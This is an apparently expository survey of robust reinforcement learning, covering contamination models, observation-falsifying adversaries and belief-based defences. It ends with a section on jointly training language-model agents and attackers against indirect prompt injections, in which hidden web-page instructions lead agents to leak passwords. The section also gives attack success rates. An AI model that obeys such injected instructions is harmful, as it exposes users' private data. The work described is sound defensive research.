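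Without rectangularity, nature's best choice in one state depends on its choices in the other states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) notes that even computing the worst case for a fixed policy is then NP-hard in general. With rectangularity, one policy is best in every state at once. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) derives this from the monotonicity of the robust update, which means that raising the values of successor states never lowers the value of the state before them.

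The condition has two common versions. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, nature chooses separately for each action, as if it saw the action first. Under s-rectangularity, it chooses for all the actions in a state together, without seeing which one the agent takes. In the matrix game with two doors, an adversary that sees the agent's choice can guard whichever door the agent picks, which leaves the agent with 0. If the adversary must instead commit to one door without seeing the choice, the agent can average ¾ by choosing at random. According to *Beyond discounted returns*, the agent's best policy against a convex s-rectangular set does not need to depend on the past, but it may have to be randomised.

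### The contamination model

Wang and Zou use an (s,a)-rectangular set that goes back to Huber's work on robust statistics in 1965. With probability 1−R the system follows the nominal distribution p, and with probability R nature sends it wherever it likes:

P(s,a) = { (1−R)p + Rq, where q is any distribution over the states }

R is the contamination rate. Since q can be anything, nature puts all of it on the state with the lowest value, and the value equation becomes:

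V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ(1−R) E V(s′) + γR minₓ V(x) ]

Here E is the average under the nominal model, and the minimum covers every state x in the problem, however far x is from s. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zou, 2022) recommends the model for systems that face random disturbances, attacks or outliers in their data.

The learning rule follows directly. With V(x) for the highest entry in state x, the agent makes this update after each step:

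Q(s,a) ← (1−α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ(1−R) V(s′) + γR minₓ V(x) ]

Wang and Zou write it for costs, with maximum and minimum exchanged. The agent can train without interference, as in Q(κ), because it reads the worst state from its own table. It also doesn't need a model of the transitions. It uses one observed next state in place of the nominal distribution, and the errors cancel over many steps because that distribution enters the equation only through an average. With 20 states and 4 actions, the agent stores 80 action values, whereas a table of transition probabilities would have 1,600 entries.

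Wang and Zou prove that the values converge with probability 1 under the usual condition on step sizes. They also bound the time this takes. With costs between 0 and 1, every entry is within 3ε of its correct value with high probability after about

1/(μ(1−γ)⁵ε²) + t/(μ(1−γ))

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here μ is the share of steps that the agent spends on the rarest combination of state and action, and t is the mixing time, roughly how long it takes before the starting state no longer affects where the agent is. If the agent visits all 80 combinations equally often, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the first term is 32 million steps. The best comparable bound for ordinary Q-learning has the same form, so on this measure robustness requires no additional experience.

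### The same policy as a lower discount factor

The last term of the value equation, γR minₓ V(x), is the same for every state and action, so it does not affect which action is best. Without this term, the equation is the ordinary value equation with γ(1−R) in place of γ.

To make this exact, let U be the ordinary value function, without an adversary, for the discount factor γ(1−R). Then

V(s) = U(s) + [γR/(1−γ)] minₓ U(x)

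satisfies the robust equation, as substitution confirms. Every robust value differs from the ordinary one by the same constant. The best policy against contamination at rate R is therefore the best ordinary policy for an agent that discounts the future by γ(1−R). Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, state this equivalence and consider the contamination set very limited for that reason.

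Contamination in effect lowers the discount factor, which makes the agent favor earlier rewards. Suppose it can collect 7 now or 10 five steps later, and it ends up in the same state at the same time either way. With γ = 0.95 and no contamination, the later reward is worth 7.74, so the agent waits. At R = 0.05, the effective discount factor falls to 0.9025, the later reward is worth 5.99, and the agent takes the 7. If it waits, there is a 23% chance that nature moves it somewhere else before it can collect the 10.

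The same result holds when the adversary is replaced by random chance. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers agents that learn from a limited set of records and mix a uniform distribution over all states into their estimated transitions, with weight ε. The additional term is then the average value of all states instead of the lowest. It is still a constant, so the best policy is again the ordinary one for the discount factor γ(1−ε). An agent that prepares for an adversary in the contamination model therefore behaves the same as one that expects jumps to uniformly random states at the same rate.

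Because of this equivalence, a designer who needs only the policy can run ordinary Q-learning with the lower discount factor. At γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, this reduces the factor 1/(1−γ)⁵ in the bound from 10 billion to about 65,000.

### Why the agent still goes to Ledge

At Ledge the agent can end the task with 10 or −100, and at Plain with 8 or 4. Suppose first that nature can send the system to any state except the endings. The agent still chooses the action wherever it lands, so Ledge is worth 10 and Plain is worth 8, and Plain is the worst state nature can choose. From Start, heading for Ledge is worth 10(1−R) + 8R = 10 − 2R and heading for Plain is worth 8, so the agent heads for Ledge at every R below 1.

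Under the κ-operator, the choice switches to Plain at κ = 0.019, because an adversary could use one of the actions at Ledge against the agent. In the contamination model, nature never uses the agent's actions, so the 110-point gap between the two actions at Ledge has no effect.

Ledge remains better at every R below 1 even if nature can redirect every move, including the last one, straight to the −100 ending. Ledge is then worth 10(1−R) − 100R and Plain is worth 8(1−R) − 100R. Both become much more dangerous, by nearly the same amount.

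### Takeovers as a smaller uncertainty set

Tessler and colleagues show that an action takeover is itself a robust Markov decision process. When the agent picks action a and the adversary would pick b, the next state follows the distribution

(1−κ) p(s′ | s,a) + κ p(s′ | s,b)

This has the same form as contamination, with κ in place of R, but q must now be a distribution that some action available in s, or a random mixture of such actions, would produce. At Start, an adversary that takes over can send the system only to Ledge or Plain. The resulting set is convex and rectangular, so the standard theory applies.

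The executed action also determines the reward, so Tessler and colleagues' set covers rewards as well as transitions. To compare this directly with contamination, we can treat the four final rewards as the values of four end states. Every takeover is then also a permitted contamination, so the contamination adversary is at least as strong. The table shows what each adversary does to Ledge and Plain when it acts with probability 0.05.

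| What the adversary chooses | Ledge | Plain | Better move from Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | 4.5 | 7.8 | Plain |
| Any state, including the −100 ending | 4.5 | 2.6 | Ledge |
| Any state except the endings | 10 | 8 | Ledge |

At Ledge, the adversary that chooses the action does as much harm as the one that can reach the −100 ending from anywhere. At Plain, the adversary that chooses the action can do no worse than 4. Plain is safer than Ledge only against this adversary, so the agent has no reason to prefer Plain against any other. The agent can defend itself by choosing its route only if the harm an adversary can do varies from place to place.

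A designer who expects takeovers should therefore not use the contamination model as a cautious substitute. It assumes a stronger adversary and gives lower values, but it can produce the policy that a takeover hurts most. In the puddle grids, the model would give the robot no reason to stay away from the puddles.

### When contamination does more than lower the discount factor

The equivalence requires nature's term to be the same for every option. This requirement fails if the contamination rate depends on the state or the action, if nature can send the system only to certain nearby states, or if the agent can escape by ending the task.

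Gate is an example of an escape. The agent can stop there and collect 5 or go on to Start. Suppose again that nature can redirect every move to the −100 ending, and that there is no ordinary discounting. Stopping exposes the agent to nature once, but going on to Start and Ledge exposes it three times. The agent should go on only if Start is worth more than 5:

10 − 220R + 110R² > 5

This holds up to R = 0.023. The rule with the lower discount factor would compare 5 with 10(1−R)², so the agent would continue for any R below 0.29. This is wrong because the rule assumes that nature can still act after the task has ended. So contamination can make an agent more careful about how long it stays exposed, but not about where it goes.

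Other uncertainty sets can also break the equivalence. A common choice is the total-variation ball, which contains every distribution that nature can reach by moving at most R of the probability from some successor states to others. Suppose the first action leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0 with equal probability, the second always leads to a state worth 4.8, and no state is worth less than 0. Ignoring rewards and discounting, the actions are worth 5 and 4.8 on average. At R = 0.1, contamination reduces both values by a tenth, to 4.5 and 4.32, so the agent still prefers the first action. Within the total-variation ball, nature can move the whole 0.1 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0, which reduces the first action's value to 4. The second action's value is again 4.32, so the agent should choose the second action.

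As Wang and Zou note, the contamination set lies inside the total-variation ball of the same size. The ball is therefore the more conservative choice, because a larger set gives nature more options and can only lower the agent's guaranteed value, as it did here from 4.5 to 4. Wang and Zou conclude instead that the ball is less conservative.

Values for the ball are also harder to learn from single observations. When the ball is centered on one observed successor, its worst distribution is the same as the worst contamination, because only one state has probability to take away. An agent that applied Wang and Zou's one-sample method to the ball would therefore learn the contamination values, which are too high for the ball.

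### Experiments on small tasks

Wang and Zou compared robust and ordinary Q-learning on three standard tasks: Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice; Cart-Pole, in which a cart balances a pole; and Taxi, in which a cab picks up and drops off a passenger. During training, every action had a probability p of sending the system to a random state. They then tested the policies without this disturbance. Over 30 runs, robust Q-learning generally received much more reward than ordinary Q-learning, and the difference grew as p and R increased.

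This experiment tests learning from a faulty simulator rather than defence against an adversary, and the discount equivalence makes its result puzzling. In a task that never ends, random jumps during training already lead ordinary Q-learning to the best policy for the discount factor γ(1−p). Robust Q-learning lowers the discount factor further, to γ(1−p)(1−R). Since the test discounts rewards by the original γ, the equivalence gives no reason to expect robust Q-learning to score better.

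These tasks end, so the equivalence doesn't apply exactly, and exposure before the end may explain part of the gain. A lower discount factor can also make learning less sensitive to noise, which may have helped with step sizes as large as the 0.8 used on Frozen Lake. Wang and Zou don't report a comparison with an ordinary Q-learner that has a lower discount factor, which could have checked this.

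They also compared their method with the adversarial training of Pinto and colleagues, again on Taxi. The opponent in adversarial training was a second learner that chose a state, and the system moved to that state with probability R. In the test, the system moved with probability p to the state with the lowest value after each action, so this time the policies faced a hostile opponent. Robust Q-learning earned more reward, and its results varied less during training. It had an advantage because it could look up the worst state in its table, while the opponent in adversarial training had to learn which state was worst. That advantage disappears when the states can't all be listed, as on a robot.

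### Larger problems and constraints

For problems too large for a table, Wang and Zou estimate values as a weighted sum of a few features of the state. The minimum over all states then causes trouble, because a tiny change in the weights can make a different state the worst one and the slope changes abruptly. They replace it with a smooth approximation, whose effect on the values is at most

(γR/(1−γ)) × ln(S)/ϱ

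where S is the number of states and a higher ϱ makes the approximation sharper. With 16 states, γ = 0.9, R = 0.1 and ϱ = 100, this is only 0.025. On Frozen Lake, the resulting method settled down in cases where its ordinary counterpart sometimes diverged. It evaluates a given policy and doesn't search for the best one. Each update also still sums over every state, so the method saves memory but not all of the computation.

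Their 2022 paper adjusts the policy directly by following the gradient of its worst-case value. For contamination, they prove that this reaches the best policy even though the worst-case value bends many times as the policy changes. They also prove that a smoothed version gets within ε of the best value after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε³. The gradient formula weights a visit t steps ahead by γᵗ(1−R)ᵗ, so the lower discount factor γ(1−R) appears here too.

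Wang and colleagues cover more general sets with two nested loops. The inner loop searches for the worst transitions for the current policy, and the outer loop improves the policy against them. The inner search can be rough at first, as long as the error permitted in each round is at most γ times that of the previous round. They prove that the method finds the best policy if the inner loop is accurate enough, even for sets that aren't rectangular, although the inner search is NP-hard for those sets.

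Contamination also makes safety constraints easier to handle. In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) seek a policy that maximises its worst-case reward while keeping its worst-case score on each constraint above a threshold. The transitions that are worst for the reward may differ from those that are worst for a constraint, and both depend on the whole policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that, as a result, no method that chooses the best action in each state separately works for general uncertainty sets. Under contamination, both worst cases reduce to the nominal model with a shorter horizon, so the agent can add the weighted constraint scores to the reward and solve one ordinary problem. They tested this on a simulated racing car.

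### One budget for all states

In the bridge example, nature had a single budget for two places. Kumar and colleagues study such budgets in general. Their set contains all models whose total deviation from the nominal one, over all states and actions together, is at most β. With Euclidean distance the set is a ball, and a rectangular model has to replace it with a box that contains it. In ten dimensions the ball fills only 0.25% of the smallest such box, and the box's corners are more than three times as far from the nominal model as any point in the ball. That distance matters because nature needs only one bad model, so volume isn't a direct measure of caution.

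The known hardness proof uses sets with many separate linear constraints. Kumar and colleagues argue that it doesn't carry over to a set with one overall limit, and they use the structure of that set to evaluate a fixed policy:

1. They consider each way b of dividing the budget among states and actions. Every division gives a rectangular set, and all of these together make up the original set.
2. Within each rectangular set, the worst model shifts probability in the same direction k everywhere, away from good successors and towards bad ones. Only the size of the shift varies.
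3. Nature's problem is therefore to find one division b and one direction k.

The policy's worst-case return is then its nominal return minus

γ × max over b and k of (k·v)(d·b) / (1 + γ k·v_b)

The dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products. The factor k·v measures how much the shift lowers the value of the next state, and d·b measures how often the policy visits the places where nature uses its budget. The denominator corrects for the shifts' effect on where the system goes, and v_b is the value function the policy would have if b were the reward. Nature gains most by using its budget in places that the policy visits often, whereas a rectangular adversary can interfere everywhere.

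Kumar and colleagues' algorithm clearly outperformed brute-force search in their experiments, but it evaluates a policy and doesn't find the best one. They also assume that β is small enough for every model in the set to have valid probabilities. This rules out environments like Ledge and Plain, in which some transitions have probability zero, because lowering a zero probability would make it negative.

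A limit on the number of takeovers is another kind of shared budget, but with this one the agent could restore the step-by-step calculation by counting the takeovers left. It can't do this with Kumar and colleagues' budget, because nature fixes the whole model in advance and the agent never sees how much of the budget nature has used.

### Long-run averages

For systems that run indefinitely, such as queues or warehouses, the average reward per step can matter more than a discounted total. Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, study s-rectangular sets under this criterion. Their equation is:

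u(s) = max over the agent's choices, min over nature's, of E[ r − g + u(s′) ]

Here g is the long-run average, and u(s) measures how much better or worse it is to start in s. Without a discount factor, the earlier convergence argument fails and the equation may have no solution. Wang and Si prove that if a solution exists, g is the best average the agent can guarantee from any starting state, and the agent can guarantee it without remembering the past.

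They also give conditions under which a solution exists. One is that, whatever fixed policy the agent follows, nature can steer the system from any state to any other, except for states that the system eventually leaves for good. The sets must also be closed and bounded. Without such conditions, a policy that remembers the past can earn strictly more than any policy that doesn't. An agent with memory may also do better than g if nature must use the same transitions throughout.

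Contamination with R above zero meets the condition, because nature can send the system anywhere. We can even write down the answer. Let U be the ordinary value function for the discount factor 1−R. Then u = U solves the equation, with

g = R × minₓ U(x)

Nature returns the system to its worst state every 1/R steps on average, and U is the expected reward between two such returns. If R = 0.1 and the lowest value is 6, the agent earns an average reward of 0.6 per step. The agent again acts impatiently, even though the criterion gives distant rewards full weight.

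### A better starting table

The bound on learning time holds for any starting table. Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, try to start from a good one. They trained the language model BERT to take a written description of a task and predict the action values that robust Q-learning would eventually reach. The agent starts from this prediction and then learns as usual. In mazes of different sizes and contamination rates, it started with a smaller error and converged faster.

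A better starting table improves the theoretical error bound only to a limited extent, because it affects only a term that shrinks with every round of learning. A constant step size adds a separate noise term that doesn't depend on the starting table and can be large enough to make the bound useless in practice. Banerjee and Tsukamoto therefore add a statistical bound based on how much the values still changed from update to update in earlier tasks. It holds at all stages of learning at once, with a probability the designer chooses, so the designer can use it to decide when to stop. In their mazes, it followed the true error more closely than the theoretical bound did. The guarantee requires the new task to be statistically similar to the earlier ones, so it would not cover an unfamiliar kind of maze.

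## An adversary who alters what the agent observes

An adversary may be able to falsify what the agent observes even if it can't choose the agent's actions or change the system's state. The agent still chooses its own action, but it bases that choice on a state it isn't in. For example, a car given a false GPS position can plan a route that would be sensible from that position and drive into a wall.

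For example, suppose that the states Ledge and Plain each have a left and a right button. At Ledge, left ends the task with a reward of +10 and right ends it with −100. At Plain, left ends it with +4 and right with +8. The adversary can make either state look like the other.

| What the agent does | Ledge | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the best button for the state it sees | −100 | 4 |
| Always presses left | 10 | 4 |
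| Always presses right | −100 | 8 |
| Tosses a coin | −45 | 6 |

The agent in the first row has learned every action value correctly, yet it performs as badly as if a takeover were certain. In the other rows the agent ignores its observations, so the adversary has no influence.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalised this problem as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one element to the ordinary model, a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show when the true state is s. This set usually contains every reading within some distance ε of the true one. The adversary follows a rule ν and shows the agent ν(s), and the agent acts with the probabilities π(ν(s),a). The reward and the next state still depend on the true state.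 For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary, the value of a state is:

V(s) = Σₐ π(ν(s),a) Q(s,a)

The action values follow from V as before, so this is the ordinary equation for an agent that acts in s as it would in ν(s). Against the strongest adversary, it becomes:

V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(s̃,a) Q(s,a)

Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its states are the true states, its actions are the observations the adversary may show, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The adversary therefore has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, and a researcher can look for it by training an ordinary learning agent, as Littman did with his soccer challengers. The values converge for the same reason as in a robust Markov decision process.

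Under this equation, an adversary who falsifies observations can only make the agent act as it would after some permitted observation, whereas one who takes over can pick any action in s. Falsifying observations is as powerful as a takeover that is certain to happen if every action is the agent's response to some permitted observation, and it has no effect if the agent responds to all permitted observations in the same way.

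### Why no policy need be best in every state

The agent can guarantee 10 at Ledge only if it presses left whichever state it observes, and 8 at Plain only if it always presses right. No policy does both, so none is best in both states.

Zhang and colleagues prove the general result with a three-state example, in which the agent can earn 1 point per step and γ is 0.99. The best ordinary policy is worth 100 in every state when there is no adversary, but 0 in every state when there is one. Choosing actions by coin toss is worth 50 in every state. Always taking the first action is worth 0 in one state and 100 in the other two, and no policy can raise that 0 without losing value in another state.

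This conflict arises because false observations force the agent to use a single response for several true states. When an adversary takes over actions instead, the agent sees the true state and can choose the best action there without changing what it does elsewhere.

The designer can still choose a best policy by weighting the starting states. If half the runs start at Ledge and half at Plain, always pressing left is best, with an average of 7.

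The result also assumes that the agent acts only on its current observation. An agent that remembers heading for Plain from Start knows where it is regardless of what it observes, so it can press right. Zhang and colleagues left policies with memory to later work.

### Training the agent to ignore small changes

Early defences trained the agent on false observations. One of them, according to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), added distorted states to the agent's stored experience and chose the distortions that made its value estimates most wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that training under attack could severely reduce a policy's performance. A simulated hopper that trained under attack half of the time scored 174 even without an attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training.

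Their alternative starts from a bound on the harm. Let D be the largest total-variation distance between the agent's action probabilities for a true state and for a permitted false one. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. The strongest adversary can then lower the value of a state by at most

2 [ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] × (largest reward) × D

When γ = 0.99 and rewards are between 0 and 1, the factor multiplying D is about 19,800. No policy can lose more than 100 points, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.005, which makes it more useful as a reason to keep D small than as a guarantee.

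The training method adds a penalty for the largest change in behaviour that a permitted false observation could cause. For Q-learning with a neural network, the penalty grows when some false observation could make another action look better than the current best one. Finding the largest change exactly is too hard for a large network, so the program either searches for it with small noisy steps or calculates an upper bound on it.

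The table gives average scores for three simulated robots without an attack and under the most damaging of five attacks. The regularised policies used the search.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Regularised training |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 733 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an adversary that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered an ordinary agent's score from 21 to −21, while the regularised agent still scored 21. For the version with the upper limit, the researchers could also certify that no change of this size would alter any of its actions in Pong. In RoadRunner, a more complicated game, they could certify only 47.5% of its actions, although the attacks they tried did not lower its score.

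These results depend heavily on the choice of attack. One common attack used the agent's own value network and barely affected the ordinary walker, which still scored 4,589 points. An attack that first learned a separate value function for the finished policy reduced the score to 914. A defence tested only against the first attack could therefore look strong even if it is weak.

### Working out the true state

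Acting the same for all nearby observations stops working when the distortion is large enough to hide differences that matter. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, had the agent reason about where it might really be. They treat the problem as a leader-follower game, the Stackelberg model that Klima and colleagues also drew on, with the agent as the leader. For each action, the agent looks up the value in every state that could have produced the observation and keeps the lowest. It then takes the action whose lowest value is highest:

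π(s̃) = argmaxₐ min over s̄ in B(s̃) of Q(s̄,a)

Whether it is in Ledge or Plain, the agent considers both states possible. Left is worth at least 4 and right could bring −100, so it presses left and gets 10 or 4.

This rule can be too cautious. The true state and the worst state that the agent imagines may lie on opposite sides of the observation, up to 2ε apart. To rule out some of the candidates, the agent keeps a set of possible true states, its belief, and updates it as follows:

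1. It begins with every state that could have produced the first observation.
2. After each action, it replaces these with all the states that the action could have led to.
3. It then removes any state that could not have produced the new observation.

An agent that left Start for Plain now has only Plain in its belief, so it presses right and collects 8.

By the same reasoning, the learning rule's target uses Q(s′,a′) as the value of the next state, where a′ is the action the agent would take after the most harmful observation there. The convergence proof for the κ-operator doesn't apply, because the choice of a′ depends on entries for other states. For example, if the right button at Ledge were worth 4.01 instead of 3.99, the agent would press right in both states, and the value of Plain would jump from 4 to 8. Sun and Zheng confirm that the values may never converge. They bound how far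 the resulting policy can fall short of the best policy without an attack, but the bound grows with the number of states and, at γ = 0.9, includes a factor of 190.

When states are continuous, the agent cannot list every state it might be in, so Sun and Zheng trained a neural network to guess a few from past observations and actions. For video games, they used a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images. An adversary who changes individual pixels nearly always produces a screen that could never occur in the game, and the model turns it back into a plausible one.

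They compared the method with ordinary deep Q-learning and with the regularised version by Zhang and colleagues. The attacks in the table come from an adversary trained with reinforcement learning. The grid contains gold and a bomb, and each score is an average over ten episodes.

| Test | Ordinary | Regularised | Belief-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, no attack | 156.5 | 20.8 | 163 |
| Grid, ε = 0.5 | −35.9 | −67.8 | 177.2 |
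| Pong, no attack | 21 | 21 | 19.9 |
| Pong, ε = 15/255 | −21 | −20 | 19.3 |
| Freeway, no attack | 34 | 30 | 28.8 |
| Freeway, ε = 15/255 | 0 | 0 | 28.8 |

The belief-based agents lost a few points in the two video games when nobody attacked, but kept nearly all of their score under attacks that defeated the other agents. Another regularised method scored 21.6 in Freeway under the strong attack because its agent had learned to move forward whatever it saw.

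Both parts of the method improved the score on the grid. Under a different attack of the same size, an agent that only assumed the worst scored −71, one that only guessed the true state scored 45.7, and one that did both scored 176. In Pong, cleaning up the image alone achieved 18.8 of the full method's 19.3 points. Sun and Zheng leave open whether a stronger adversary could learn to manipulate the agent's belief.

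### Does the protection come from the values or the decision?

The belief-based agent assumes the worst both when it learns its values and when it acts. The search before every action is slow, so it would help if a table of pessimistic values were enough. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* tested this in November 2026 by combining two ways of learning the values with two ways of using them. The tasks were a small grid, a continuous version of it, and balancing a pole on a cart. The small-grid experiments used 500 random seeds, and some of the learned attackers could observe the agent's belief.

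Most of the protection came from assuming the worst when choosing an action. Pessimistic learning added a little on the small grid and nothing measurable on the continuous one. An agent that trained on false observations, but learned ordinary values and acted greedily on them, did about as well under attack as standard Q-learning.

In the two-button example, the entries 10, −100, 4 and 8 are correct with or without an adversary. An agent that looks up the best action for the state it sees gets −100 at Ledge, while an agent that checks both possible states gets 10 from the same table, so the caution has to be in how the agent chooses its action. With the κ-operator, the agent knows its true state and can act greedily, so all of the caution has to be in the values.

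Caution also reduced the agent's reward when the observations were accurate. On the small grid, the agent's belief rarely narrowed to a single state, so it kept guarding against an adversary that wasn't there. Similarly, an agent that starts at Plain with working sensors collects 4 under the worst-case rule, when it could have collected 8.

Other work from 2026 considers different attacks or guarantees. *TCRL* (2026) deals with distortions that are linked from one step to the next, for agents that must also keep a safety cost low. It trains a network to estimate the worst-case safety cost directly, so it needs no simulated attacker. Schott and colleagues, who trained their half-cheetah on falsified sensor readings, expect such training to teach an agent to filter out noise and recover from isolated errors, but not necessarily to prefer a safer route. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive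 Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* seeks a guaranteed minimum for the return. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues had considered such a guarantee impossible for most tasks.

### Language-model agents that read hostile text

A language-model agent completes tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email program. It observes the pages and messages that these tools return, and an attacker may have written part of them. Instructions hidden in such text are called indirect prompt injections. An agent that follows them may send a password to a stranger, even though it still chooses all of its own actions.

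Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, trained an agent and an attacker together. At each step the attacker adds text to a web page, and the agent reads the page and chooses a tool call. An episode lasts at most five steps and ends with one of three results:

| Result | Agent's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private information | −1 | +1 |
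| The agent completes the task | +1 | −1 |
| The task fails or time runs out | −1 | −1 |

The paper calls this a zero-sum game, but the last row adds up to −2. The attacker gains nothing by merely spoiling the task, so the agent gets little practice against sabotage. The agent also loses no more by leaking a password than by failing. If continuing a task leads to a leak with probability q and to success otherwise, continuing is worth 1 − 2q. Giving up is worth −1, so the agent should continue however likely a leak is.

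Both models first imitated successful episodes from larger models and then trained with reinforcement learning. An agent that practises only against the newest attacker can forget how to resist older attacks, which the attacker may then rediscover. Wang and colleagues therefore paired the agent with a random earlier version of the attacker in each episode, while the attacker always faced the newest agent.

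On new tasks in BrowserGym, a set of web tasks, the resulting agent leaked less than agents trained with any of the other methods. It was then tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark it had not trained on. With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the base model, the attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 5.4% and task success rose from 24.4% to 25.8%. With Qwen3 14B, attack success fell from 1.6% to 1.4%. An older adversarial method did equally well with Gemma, but training against only the newest attacker resulted in an attack success rate of 6.6%.

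These improvements are small, partly because the rates were already low. A low rate does not always mean an agent is hard to deceive. *AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, notes that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection works. Gemma completed only a quarter of its legitimate tasks, so it may have failed at some of the malicious ones too.

### A larger test against attackers that adapt

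*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker inject text several times during a task and adjust each attempt to the agent's response. The agent receives 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for failing it safely and −1 if the attack succeeds. With the same choice as before, it should now give up once q exceeds 0.6. The attacker receives 1 for a successful attack and otherwise at most 0.05, for producing valid text. The paper explicitly treats the game as general-sum, meaning one side's gain need not be the other's loss.

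They started from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and trained both the agent and the attacker against current and earlier opponents. They then used the trained attackers to challenge stronger language models, kept 5,760 runs in which those models completed the task safely, and trained the agent to imitate those runs. The table shows the results on 1,187 test cases with an adaptive attacker.

| Agent | Attack succeeds | Task completed safely |
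|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Trained against the newest attacker only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Trained against current and earlier attackers | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then imitation of safe runs | 0.2% | 76.2% |

After reinforcement learning against an adversary, one attack in four still succeeded. Imitation brought the largest drop in successful attacks, but the adversarial stage contributed to that drop. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of imitation, the attack success rate was 15.0% with neither the trained agent nor the trained attackers, 9.0% with only the trained agent, 6.0% with only the trained attackers, and 0.25% with both. Without an attack, the final agent completed slightly more tasks than the original model (80.5% compared with 77.9%), so there was no sign of the excessive caution that the belief-based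 agent showed on the grid.

When four stored attackers each had two attempts at every case, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases. A new attacker that continued to train against the frozen agent never succeeded in more than 0.6% of the runs in which it could inject text. But in AgentLAB, another benchmark, where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, 14.1% succeeded, compared with 37.4% before training. The attacker in training had the same base model as the agent, and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues warn that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses that this one missed. AgentLAB's tasks also differ, so its higher rate isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the 0.2% rate may apply only to attackers similar to those the agent trained against.

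OpenAI has used this approach for its commercial models. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that the company's attacker, GPT-Red, learned by playing against a varied set of defending models. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on the company's hardest benchmark. That benchmark measures direct prompt injections, so the result doesn't show how well the model handles instructions hidden in tool outputs. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends joint training to a wider range of tool tasks and attacks, and also reports better resistance with no loss of general ability.

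### What carries over from the tabular theory

Once a language-model agent is no longer being trained, attacking it is an ordinary decision problem, as it is in a small tabular problem. Researchers can therefore train an attacker against the fixed agent, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues did. Unlike the tabular calculation, which finds the strongest adversary, a language-model attacker finds only some of the possible attacks, so its success rate is a lower bound on what the strongest attacker could achieve.

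*Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025) argues that a defender at equilibrium can handle any adversarial prompt safely. This guarantee is harder to transfer because training may stop far from an equilibrium. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues continued adversarial training without the imitation stage, six attackers still succeeded against the agent in 15% to 31% of the runs where they could inject text.

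The guarantee also depends on the rewards. In a zero-sum game, it holds even against opponents with other aims, but general-sum games, including the one in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026), have no such guarantee. An agent at equilibrium against an attacker that wants passwords may do badly against one that only wants the task to fail.

The defences against false sensor readings don't carry over directly either. They rely on a limited set B(s), such as all images within 1/255 of the true one. An attacker who writes part of a web page can write almost anything, so the agent cannot check every possible case for the worst one. It also cannot respond to every version of the page in the same way, because the page contains the flight prices or email addresses that it needs. The injected text really is on the page, so it is not a false reading, and the agent has to work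 out which parts of the page are information and which are someone else's instructions.

The takeover probability is also unknown. The rewards and training rules of these systems do not include κ, and the designers decide how many training runs contain an attack. In the main test by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 1,355 of the 1,512 cases contained an attack. That share does not measure how often an agent would encounter hostile text on the web, where attackers choose their targets and will try more often if their attempts succeed.

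The missing probability matters less here than it did at Start, where the agent had to choose a route before it knew whether a takeover would come. A language-model agent still controls its actions after reading the injected text, so if it can recognise the attack, it can refuse then and lose nothing on clean pages. It needs an estimate of the risk for decisions it makes before reading the page, such as whether to open an unknown page while it has access to the user's passwords.
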